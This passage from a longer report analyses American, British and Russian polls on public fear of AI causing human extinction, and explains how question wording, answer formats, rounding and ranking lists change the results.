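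The headline figures differ by forty points, but those in the last column differ by only five. Part of that agreement may be luck, since people can be very concerned about a threat without thinking it probable, and "significant" doesn't mean quite the same as "high". Still, the three polls were fairly consistent in autumn 2026. Between a third and two fifths of American adults gave a strong answer about AI as a danger to human existence, and a further quarter to a third chose a middling answer when they were offered one.

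None of these words corresponds to a specific percentage. A person who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% might call it high because the stakes are so great, or moderate because extinction probably won't happen.

### One question repeated since 2023

The safest way to measure change is to ask the same question again. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports the result of the April 2023 question about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 result for the same wording, and YouGov published two more in 2025.

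| Date | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered most of that loss by June 2025. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June 2025 poll. The margin on a change between two polls of that size is nearly 6 points, so the 6-point rise from March to June is borderline and could be chance. The ten-point fall is less likely to be chance. AI systems improved throughout those twenty months, so public concern doesn't depend only on what the technology can do. The April 2023 poll came soon after the open letter calling for a pause, and the fall may reflect declining news coverage of the letter.

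By September 2026, liberals were more worried than conservatives that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. In 2023 the two groups had been about equally worried, with 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives concerned.

Concern rose by 19 points among liberals, but the effect on the national figure depends on how many adults are liberal. If a quarter were, and nobody else changed their mind, national concern would rise by less than 5 points. Even among liberals, YouGov found only 61% concerned, compared with Quinnipiac's 73% in the same month. The difference between the two polls must therefore come largely from how the pollsters asked and whom they reached, not from a sudden rise in fear in September.

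The Pew Research Center found almost the same movement on a much milder question, whether people feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in both 2023 and June 2026. Over that period, the share rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans. It changed most among liberal Democrats, rising from 45% to 63%, and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

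When Pew ran its survey in June, before most of the summer's alarming news, liberals had already grown much warier of AI in general. The events of July to September can't have started that shift, but they may have added to it or turned general wariness into a fear of extinction. There are no results for YouGov's question between June 2025 and September 2026 to show when liberals' views on extinction changed.

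Conservative Republicans became much less concerned about AI in daily life, but conservatives' concern about AI ending humanity barely changed. Perhaps they warmed to AI as a Republican president championed it, but still thought it might one day be lethal. The comparison is rough because the two pollsters define their groups slightly differently.

Some of the increase among liberals may also have come from people who were already worried becoming more willing to say so. In 2023, a person who said that AI might end the human race risked sounding like a crank. By September 2026, the heads of the leading companies were giving similar warnings, and about half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who did so were sincere.

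### Differences by party

Democrats and liberals now give more worried answers on most questions, but the size of the gap varies widely. The table adds two YouGov results to those already described. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% of Americans were concerned. In mid-September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported how many people in each party called the risks of AI "very serious".

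| Answer, pollster and date in 2026 | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, September) | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| High risk of extinction (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October) | Democrats 40% | Republicans 24% | 16 |
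| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September) | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| Concerned about a technology ending humanity (YouGov, early 2026) | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% | 7 |

The two smallest gaps come from polls taken before the summer. Opinion may have divided further after Trump dismissed the warnings, but the questions differ too much to be sure. A CBS News poll taken in the same week as Politico's found that people's worries did not closely follow party lines.

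The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks Politico's result down by answer. The same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, called the destruction of humanity almost certain, and nearly equal shares, 27% and 29%, called the risk moderate. Almost all of the difference was in the answer "significant", which 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose. (These figures add up to 61% and 72%, slightly more than the totals in the table.) Six in ten Trump voters therefore saw at least a moderate risk from a technology whose fast development their candidate supports.

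### Age and experience with AI

In 2023, both YouGov and Rethink Priorities found younger Americans more worried about extinction than older ones. The age pattern is less clear in the autumn 2026 polls. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, but that is a much broader complaint than fear of extinction. CBS News found that views didn't closely follow age, and Politico's poll found concern in every age group.

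In a Russian poll, worry about AI rose with age, the reverse of the American pattern. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the research group Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears that AI could get out of human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control of AI real"), 18% said definitely justified and 41% rather justified, while 31% thought the fears exaggerated. The share who called them justified rose steadily from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. The question was about losing control, not extinction, so the results can't be compared directly with the American ones, but they suggest that the young aren't the most fearful everywhere.

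Unfamiliarity with AI may also explain people's fears. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, argued that Politico's six-country results fit the usual pattern of a panic over new technology, with few harms today and much fear of the future. He noted that a third or more of respondents in every country except Spain rarely or never used AI, Digi24 reports. He expects the fear to fade as people get to know the technology.

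In earlier American polls, people more familiar with AI were more concerned that it would end humanity, which counts against the claim that familiarity calms this fear. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 poll, 36% of people overall were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

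These figures could have other explanations. Frequent users in 2023 were probably younger than average, and younger people were more worried. A few careless respondents who ticked the top answer to every question would also appear to be heavy users with grave fears. And Chilson may be right about ordinary harms. In June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 26% of Americans as a whole. People who use AI seem more likely to like it, but in the figures from 2023 and 2024, the people closest to the technology were the most worried that it could cause human extinction.

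## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Two pollsters may get different results because they worded the question differently, but also because they questioned different people at different times. A few researchers have put two versions of a question to the same people, or to similar people only days apart, so their results show more clearly how much the wording changes the answer.

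### Naming a cause

In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how concerned they were about the end of the human race before it mentioned any possible cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same questionnaire, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so.

These answers don't fit together. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned that the human race will end. For probabilities, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule: the chance that two things are both true can't exceed the chance of either one. So human extinction caused by AI can't be likelier than human extinction from any cause. YouGov described its own result as an example of the conjunction fallacy, which means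 breaking this rule.

The three-point gap between concern about AI and concern about extinction in general is about as large as the poll's margin of error, so it is weak evidence by itself. Another of the poll's results is much stronger evidence that wording matters. Only 17% of respondents were not concerned about any of the nine causes YouGov listed, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of respondents were therefore concerned about a particular cause of extinction but had not said they were concerned when YouGov asked about extinction in general.

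People's answers may still be consistent, because the conjunction rule applies to probabilities and YouGov was measuring concern. Someone asked about "the end of the human race" may picture the sun burning out and feel little concern, then picture a war next year when asked about "nuclear weapons". Everyone also answered the general question first. Going through nine causes may have given people new reasons to worry, in which case 43% is too low and the later answers are better considered. Or each cause may have prompted a reflexive "yes, that's worrying". To distinguish these two explanations, YouGov would have had to ask a random half of the sample the general question last.

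YouGov addressed the complaint about priming by moving a passage on AI's "profound risks to society and humanity" from just before the question on extinction to after it. Concern about AI was 46% both times, but YouGov changed several things at once. Moving the alarming passage may have lowered concern while the list of other catastrophes raised it, so that the two effects cancelled out.

### Percentages and odds

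The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it changed the form of the answer. Alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity, it surveyed 912 college graduates, who first answered in percentages. The institute then showed the same people ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Ezra Karger gives the medians for both rounds in an interview published by 80,000 Hours.

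| Extinction by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

This result complicates the claim that ordinary people see a non-trivial chance of extinction from AI. In percentages, at least half of the sample put the chance at 1% or more, but in odds, at least half put it at 1 in 30 million or less. The format even affects how many people count as seeing any chance above zero. People who answer in percentages can write 0, but no value of X makes a 1-in-X chance equal to zero, so everyone who answers in odds counts as seeing some chance.

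The institute changed both the format and the examples, and both probably affected the answers, so the odds should not be taken as what people had believed all along. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of rare dangers. Their estimates differed greatly depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or as "x in 100,000". Seeing the probabilities of comparable risks did not shrink that difference, but it did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events.

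Karger's team then repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number remaining. Karger isn't sure why. They may have a poor sense of small probabilities, or they may have been trying to say "very unlikely" in whatever terms the survey provided. If the second explanation is right, an answer of 1 in 30 million partly reflects which examples the researchers picked. Percentages may have the same problem, since a scale from 0 to 100 suggests that a normal answer has one or two digits.

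Some people may also have misread the odds. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing "1 in x" figures can think a bigger denominator means a bigger risk, so that 1 in 700 seems worse than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake would write a very large X to express a great danger.

Comparisons can push an estimate up as well as down. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting in a given year, and she guessed less than one in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She raised her estimate at least threefold, because she thought stings probably killed slightly more people than lightning did.

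When asked for odds instead of percentages, people seemed to keep roughly the same view of AI's share of the danger, even though their estimates of its absolute size fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. The median for AI was two fifths of the median for all causes in percentages, and half in odds. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to how individuals saw AI's share.

People also give higher percentages for longer periods. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online study of 395 Americans, found median estimates for extinction from any cause of 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. These are fairly close to what a steady annual risk would produce, since one that adds up to 5% over a century would give about 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. The 5% also matches what the institute's respondents said in percentages. But the estimates would still rise in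 the same proportions, and the two surveys would still agree, if everyone had divided their answers by 600,000, so agreement between surveys that report percentages can't show that people mean those percentages literally.

A better test uses events whose true frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. The institute had begun such an experiment by September 2024, and answers from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of rare events than others. It had not yet asked superforecasters or experts to answer in odds. Doing so might also lower their medians, which journalists quote much more often than the public's.

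### When 50% means "no idea"

Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, often get too many answers of exactly 50%. In two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found that this "blip" appeared when people could write any number, but vanished when they chose from a scale with explicit options. Their explanation is that some people use "fifty-fifty" to mean they don't know, and so write down 50%. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) examined what makes the blip larger or smaller.

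People who answer 50% to mean that they have no idea can raise the mean estimate for extinction from AI a lot, because most other answers are much lower. Suppose a tenth of the respondents in the June 2023 poll did this. They would account for 5 of the 26 points in the mean, and leaving them out would reduce it to about 23%. That is too small a drop to explain why the mean was so high. If everyone else averaged 10%, four in ten respondents would have had to answer this way to bring the mean up to 26%.

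Pollsters can't avoid the blip at 50% by using words instead of numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both, to see how well they understood them. The blip was less of a problem with numbers, alone or alongside words, than with words alone. A simpler precaution is to explain the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not, and that anything higher means it is more likely than not. An instruction like this helps only people who already have a belief to express.

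### Causes that add up to more than the whole

When people judge the probability of each cause separately, their answers tend to add up to too much. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Spelling out what a description includes usually raises the probability people give. For example, people think a person is more likely to have died of "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than of "a natural cause", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

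Tversky and Koehler tested whether respondents were reasonably taking a researcher's mention of cancer as a hint that cancer is common. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The researchers had not chosen the digit, so it gave no hint about the answer, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

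In a survey about extinction, for example, a pollster might ask someone for the chance that humanity dies out by 2100 and then ask about five causes separately.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Any cause | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 8% |
| AI | 6% |
| Pandemic | 5% |
| Climate change | 5% |
| Asteroid | 1% |
| Sum of the five causes | 25% |

Humanity can die out only once, so her five answers should add up to no more than 10%, unless two causes contribute to the same extinction. Perhaps she judged each danger as if the others didn't exist. In that case, the chance of surviving all five is 0.92 × 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 77%. That leaves a 23% chance of extinction, still more than twice her first answer.

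Her answers are inconsistent, but they don't reveal which one is wrong. If her total of 10% is right, she should cut her estimate for each cause by three fifths, which lowers AI from 6% to 2.4%. If she forgot about pandemics and AI when she gave the total, she should raise it to about 23% and can keep her estimate for AI. A pollster who asks only about AI won't discover the inconsistency. The same tendency probably explains why AI researchers, as a group, gave a higher probability to disaster through loss of control than to disaster from AI in general.

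Karmarkar (2022) cites studies in which listing the causes of an outcome made it seem more likely, for outcomes as varied as product failures, trial verdicts and a patient's survival. According to *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events*, people's estimates of how often things have happened to them can add up in the same inconsistent way, so a somewhat arbitrary choice about how specific to make a question can produce widely different answers.

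But the parts don't always add up to more than the whole. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which they add up to less, and they attribute both errors partly to differences in the supporting evidence that people bring to mind. Mentioning AI in a poll might do little to raise the answer of someone who knows it only as a way to write emails, because she may have less to bring to mind than someone who has seen many films about killer robots. This may be one reason why AI's prominence differs so much between people who pick causes from a list and people who have to recall them unaided.

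### Rounding near zero

People who answer in whole percentages have to round a tiny chance to 0 or 1%, and 1% is 300,000 times as large as a chance of 1 in 30 million. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies, such as a number out of every 100,000 people, are more useful for describing probabilities below 1%.

Rounding errors near zero don't cancel out. Suppose 100 people all think the chance is 0.01%, but half of them write 0% and half write 1%. Rounding down understates their belief by 0.01 percentage points, while rounding up overstates it by 0.99, so the mean is 0.5%, fifty times what they believe. Half a point is trivial for a population whose mean is 26%, but for a group of sceptics, rounding can account for nearly all of the risk they seem to report.

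Rounding to 5, 10 or 20% can also hide changes of opinion. If the typical belief rises from 4% to 6% but most people write 5% in both years, the median stays at 5%. This could partly explain why AI researchers' medians didn't change between 2022 and 2023.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Changing what people know also changes their answers, even when the question stays the same. Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on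 human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 filled in the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 people who did both. The main question was how likely extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, would be if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People answered by choosing one of seven probability bands.

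The median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band afterwards. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each band, but that makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (54 of 89) stayed in the same band, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. When about half of an audience is on each side of a boundary between bands this wide, a few people crossing it can move the median by 20 points.

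The 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments changed their answers the most. Nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. In the institute's tournament, reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. People without a settled opinion may change their minds more after an hour of argument than people with one do after months.

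The study can't show how much of the change was due to persuasion. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just listened to a talk about extinction may have felt pressure to report a higher figure, although the survey was anonymous. No comparison group heard a sceptic, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. The middle band was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which made it an obvious choice for people who had no idea. Before the talk, only 17% were very or completely confident in their answers.

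The study is almost worthless as evidence about the public because its respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title. The organisers advertised it mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to a bookshop's mailing list. Almost half of the 89 respondents had heard or read a great deal about the arguments or considered themselves experts, and only one had heard nothing. Self-selection affected their answers to the CAIS statement. Before the event, 93% agreed with it, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey that used the same words. The groups also differed in age and were surveyed two years apart, but those differences probably don't explain all of the 53-point gap. Knowing more about the subject doesn't explain it either, since people who knew a lot gave much the same answers before the talk as people who knew a little.

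### Whether a repeated question can still show change

Pollsters can reasonably argue that a question with biased wording can still measure change over time. If the wording adds ten points to reported concern, it should add ten points every time the question is asked, so the difference between two years will be correct even though both levels are wrong.

The defence holds only if the error stays constant, and keeping the same words doesn't guarantee that. YouGov's second April poll accidentally tested this. A third of the respondents saw the exact question from the first poll about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, though concern about AI ending humanity didn't change over the same few days. The other respondents saw either a plain version or one that added the critics' arguments, and their support was 57% and 60% respectively.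 Support therefore differed by 8 points between polls with identical wording, but by at most 4 points between the three wordings in the second poll. Opinion may really have cooled, since the open letter calling for a pause was fresher news during the first poll. But the drop may also have come from moving the question to after the list of ways for humanity to end.

An error can also shrink as people learn about a subject. Suppose that in one year 30 people out of 100 answer 50% because they have no idea, and the other 70 think the chance is 10%. The mean is 22%. A few years later, 20 of the undecided have settled on 10%, and the mean is 14%. A newspaper reports that fear of AI has dropped by a third, although nobody who held an opinion has become less afraid. The effect of naming AI in the question should also change over time, being strongest when few people have thought of AI as a cause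 of extinction and weaker after a summer of news about that risk.

A large change in one group is better evidence of a real shift in opinion than a small change in every group. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals in YouGov's polling and hardly changed among conservatives. Both groups answered the same question, so faulty wording could explain the difference only if its effect had grown among liberals alone. That could have happened if liberals had become more willing to admit to the fear. Rounding, or answering 50% to mean "not sure", couldn't explain it, because YouGov didn't ask for numbers.

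A pollster could test whether a rise in numerical estimates comes from the question's format by asking a random half of each year's sample for a percentage and the other half for odds. The two medians would probably be very far apart every year, but if both rose together, the format would be a much less likely explanation for the rise.

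## Where AI ranks among possible causes of extinction

Asking people to compare dangers avoids some of the problems with asking for percentages, because someone who has no idea what 2% means may still be sure that nuclear war worries her more than AI. But AI's rank depends on how many answers people can give and whether the pollster shows them a list.

### Naming the single most likely cause

In an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. It estimated that 42% of adults would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Climate change ranked second, and AI ranked last of the five specific causes, behind an asteroid impact.

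A question that allows only one answer doesn't show how likely respondents consider the causes they didn't pick. In the same poll, an estimated 22% of adults thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. Even if that group included everyone who named AI as the most likely cause, at least 18% of adults held that view but didn't pick AI.

An estimated 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI, but this doesn't mean that Republicans feared it more. Respondents could choose only one cause, and Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change. Some of the Republicans who didn't choose climate change seem to have chosen AI instead. Men's answers differed from women's in much the same way.

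### Rating every threat

In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine threats one at a time, so respondents could express concern about any number of them. The likelihood figures below for a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid come from a summary of the poll by the radio station 98 Rock, *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023).

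| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | Call it at least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 56% |
| Climate change | 52% | 53% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 50% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth by concern but seventh by likelihood. It was the only threat for which more people were concerned than thought extinction likely, though the gap between those two shares was only two percentage points and could easily be due to chance. By contrast, half of the respondents thought an asteroid at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 37% were concerned about one. Perhaps they pictured an asteroid striking in the distant future and AI becoming a threat within their lifetimes.

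The likelihood figures add up to 463%, so the average respondent called between four and five of the nine causes at least somewhat likely to end humanity. A quarter said this about an alien invasion. AI's figure was much higher, at 44%, but the other ratings make it hard to treat all of it as considered belief.

The gap between concern about AI and concern about nuclear weapons, which topped the list, varied a lot between groups. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Concern about nuclear weapons hardly differed by age, so it must have been near two thirds at every age. Frequent users of AI tools were also far more concerned about AI than people who never used them, but the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%).

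### Choosing up to three

YouGov has also asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. It began asking this in Britain in 2016, when nuclear war ranked first (YouGov, *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most*). AI's share comes from YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023), and the most complete British results come from its January 2022 survey of 1,747 adults (YouGov, 2022). The last column shows how 1,128 American citizens answered the same question for YouGov in August 2025.

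| Cause | Britain, 2016 | Britain, January 2022 | Britain, after the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Britain, 2023 | United States, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| Pandemic | 27% | 30% | – | 29% | 26% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 26% | 25% | – | 20% | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 7% | 17% | 16% |

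The British shares follow the news. YouGov found that nuclear war gained 18 points within weeks of Russia's invasion, while the other causes barely moved. AI was the only cause on the list to gain over the next 15 months, rising 10 points. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the CAIS statement made headlines.

A more recent British wave surveyed 2,225 adults on 20 and 21 January 2025 (Field 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). About two thirds chose nuclear war, according to Shawcroft's article for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*. The share choosing nuclear war was still rising nearly three years after the invasion of Ukraine, so the jump in 2022 was not just a brief reaction.

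In August 2025, Americans ranked AI fifth among possible causes of extinction, one percentage point ahead of a volcano or tsunami. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that 9 to 16% of people across several countries included AI among their choices, far fewer than the 53 to 65% who included nuclear war.

When people have to choose among threats, they drop the ones they don't take seriously. In the rating poll of April 2023, 25% of Americans called an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but when asked to choose in August 2025, only 2% chose it. The figure for AI fell from 44% to 16%, and for nuclear weapons from 70% to 55%. The polls are more than two years apart, but opinion about aliens can't have changed that much, so most of the drop must come from the change in question format.

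Limited choices also distort comparisons between parties. In the August 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but this doesn't show that Republicans were more worried about it. Democrats more often used their choices on other threats, with 56% choosing climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and 35% choosing a pandemic, compared with 19%. In the ABC poll of October 2026, where people rated the risk from AI separately, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction. Democrats' views probably hardened in the intervening year, so the change in question format may not explain the whole difference between the polls.

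A cause's rank also depends on how the pollster divides up the dangers. In January 2022, YouGov asked Britons whether technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid, was more likely to lead to human extinction. They chose the environment by 51% to 27%. But nuclear war narrowly came first on YouGov's list of individual causes. The list split environmental causes into several entries, including climate change, asteroids, volcanoes and tsunamis, solar flares and the death of the bees, but gave nuclear war only one. AI also has a single entry. If a pollster split it into AI that escapes human control and AI that helps terrorists make weapons, each would probably rank lower than AI does now, even if nobody had changed their mind.

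### Naming causes without a list

In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked respondents to write in the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without showing them a list, which would have suggested answers. They recruited adults in Great Britain on Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024, and kept 1,452 of the 1,496 who started. Respondents didn't know the subject until they had entered the survey. The researchers weighted the answers by age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote in that summer's general election.

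Free recall produces thousands of short written answers. To sort them, Elsey and Moss drew up 18 categories of danger, plus one for other answers and one for nonsense. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model made by OpenAI, assign each answer to a category and rate how well it fitted. They then gave the model each answer again, with its category and the definition, to check the match. Finally, a human coder reviewed and corrected the results, which was much quicker than coding from scratch because the answers were sorted by category and by the model's ratings.

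The category definitions affect the results. Elsey and Moss counted "robots" as AI but gave "technology" its own category, so AI's total excludes respondents who wrote "technology" but meant AI. They also separated nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from war in general, and climate change from pollution.

| Cause that people named | Estimated share of British adults |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
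| Nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Cosmic events, such as asteroids and solar flares | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

Climate change ranks first in this table only because the researchers counted the kinds of war separately. In total, 75% named war or weapons of mass destruction, while 65% named climate change or other environmental damage. Since 42% named weapons of mass destruction, another 33% must have named war without mentioning them. AI would rank well below any of these however the answers were grouped.

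Men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. They may also have named AI slightly more often, but the difference could be zero. More educated people named nuclear weapons more often. Older people named climate change somewhat less often. If 58% of one age group named it, the statistical model implies that about 51% of a group 20 years older would. People from ethnic groups other than White or Asian named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics less often than White respondents did, and tended to name AI more often.

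AI came up most often among voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party whose manifesto raised no concerns about AI. Elsey and Moss aren't confident about the reason, but they suggest that because Reform voters seldom named climate change, more of them may have had a space left for a less obvious danger. Something similar seems to have happened among American Republicans. They propose asking voters to rate each danger separately, which would show whether Reform voters really take AI more seriously.

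### An American series since 2022

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, has asked Americans a similar question since December 2022. It asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as "aware" of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they write "technology".

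The series reached 24% in a wave that Existential Risk Observatory first reported without a date. Its follow-up, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk), dates that wave to December 2025 and adds one from after the summer of 2026. The margins below assume that each wave was a random sample of 300 people.

| Wave | Named AI among three causes | Margin of error in points |
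|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 2.9 |
| April 2023 | 12% | 3.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4.0 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 4.8 |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% | 5.4 |

For the December 2025 wave, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300), or about 4.8 percentage points. That would probably put the true share between 19% and 29%, though the real uncertainty is larger because the respondents were volunteers from Prolific. Elsey and Moss also list weighting among their study's improvements on the Observatory's earlier work, which suggests that the American figures describe Prolific's users more than the whole country.

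In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto calls the method rough and says that some participants don't take every question seriously and that some answers contradict themselves. He doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself and puts more trust in the trend. That seems reasonable, since the same faults probably affected every wave of the survey. The rises from 15% to 24% and from 24% to 34% both exceed the margins of error for a change between two such samples, which are about 6 and 7 points respectively.

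The Observatory also claims that the rise is accelerating. AI gained 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025, then 10 points in less than a year. But with samples this small, the latest rise could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points, and the low end of that range would mean no acceleration. The Observatory calls this conclusion more speculative because it has so few waves of data. It attributes the latest rise to faster progress in AI and to the summer's incidents, which got a lot of media attention. If answers about AI respond to news as answers about nuclear war did after the invasion of Ukraine, news could account for a jump of this size.

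### Why a list helps AI

In Britain, 17% of people picked AI from YouGov's list in 2023, but only 9% named it unprompted in Elsey and Moss's 2024 survey. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%, partly because people gave more answers when unprompted. About nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's respondents named exactly three causes, while YouGov's chose about two on average. More answers per person should raise every cause's percentage, so AI's fall is larger than these percentages suggest. AI made up roughly one in twelve of the choices from the list and one in thirty of the unprompted answers.

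Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI when they think of extinction, but find the idea plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list shows them that it's an acceptable answer. YouGov's list also included zombies and aliens, which may have made AI seem like a more serious answer by comparison. The coding rules may also have contributed, since someone who would write "technology" in a blank space could still tick "robots / artificial intelligence".

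Timing could explain some of the gap. YouGov asked its question days after the CAIS statement, and Elsey and Moss asked theirs more than a year later, when AI was less of a novelty. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity fell in the United States over roughly the same period.

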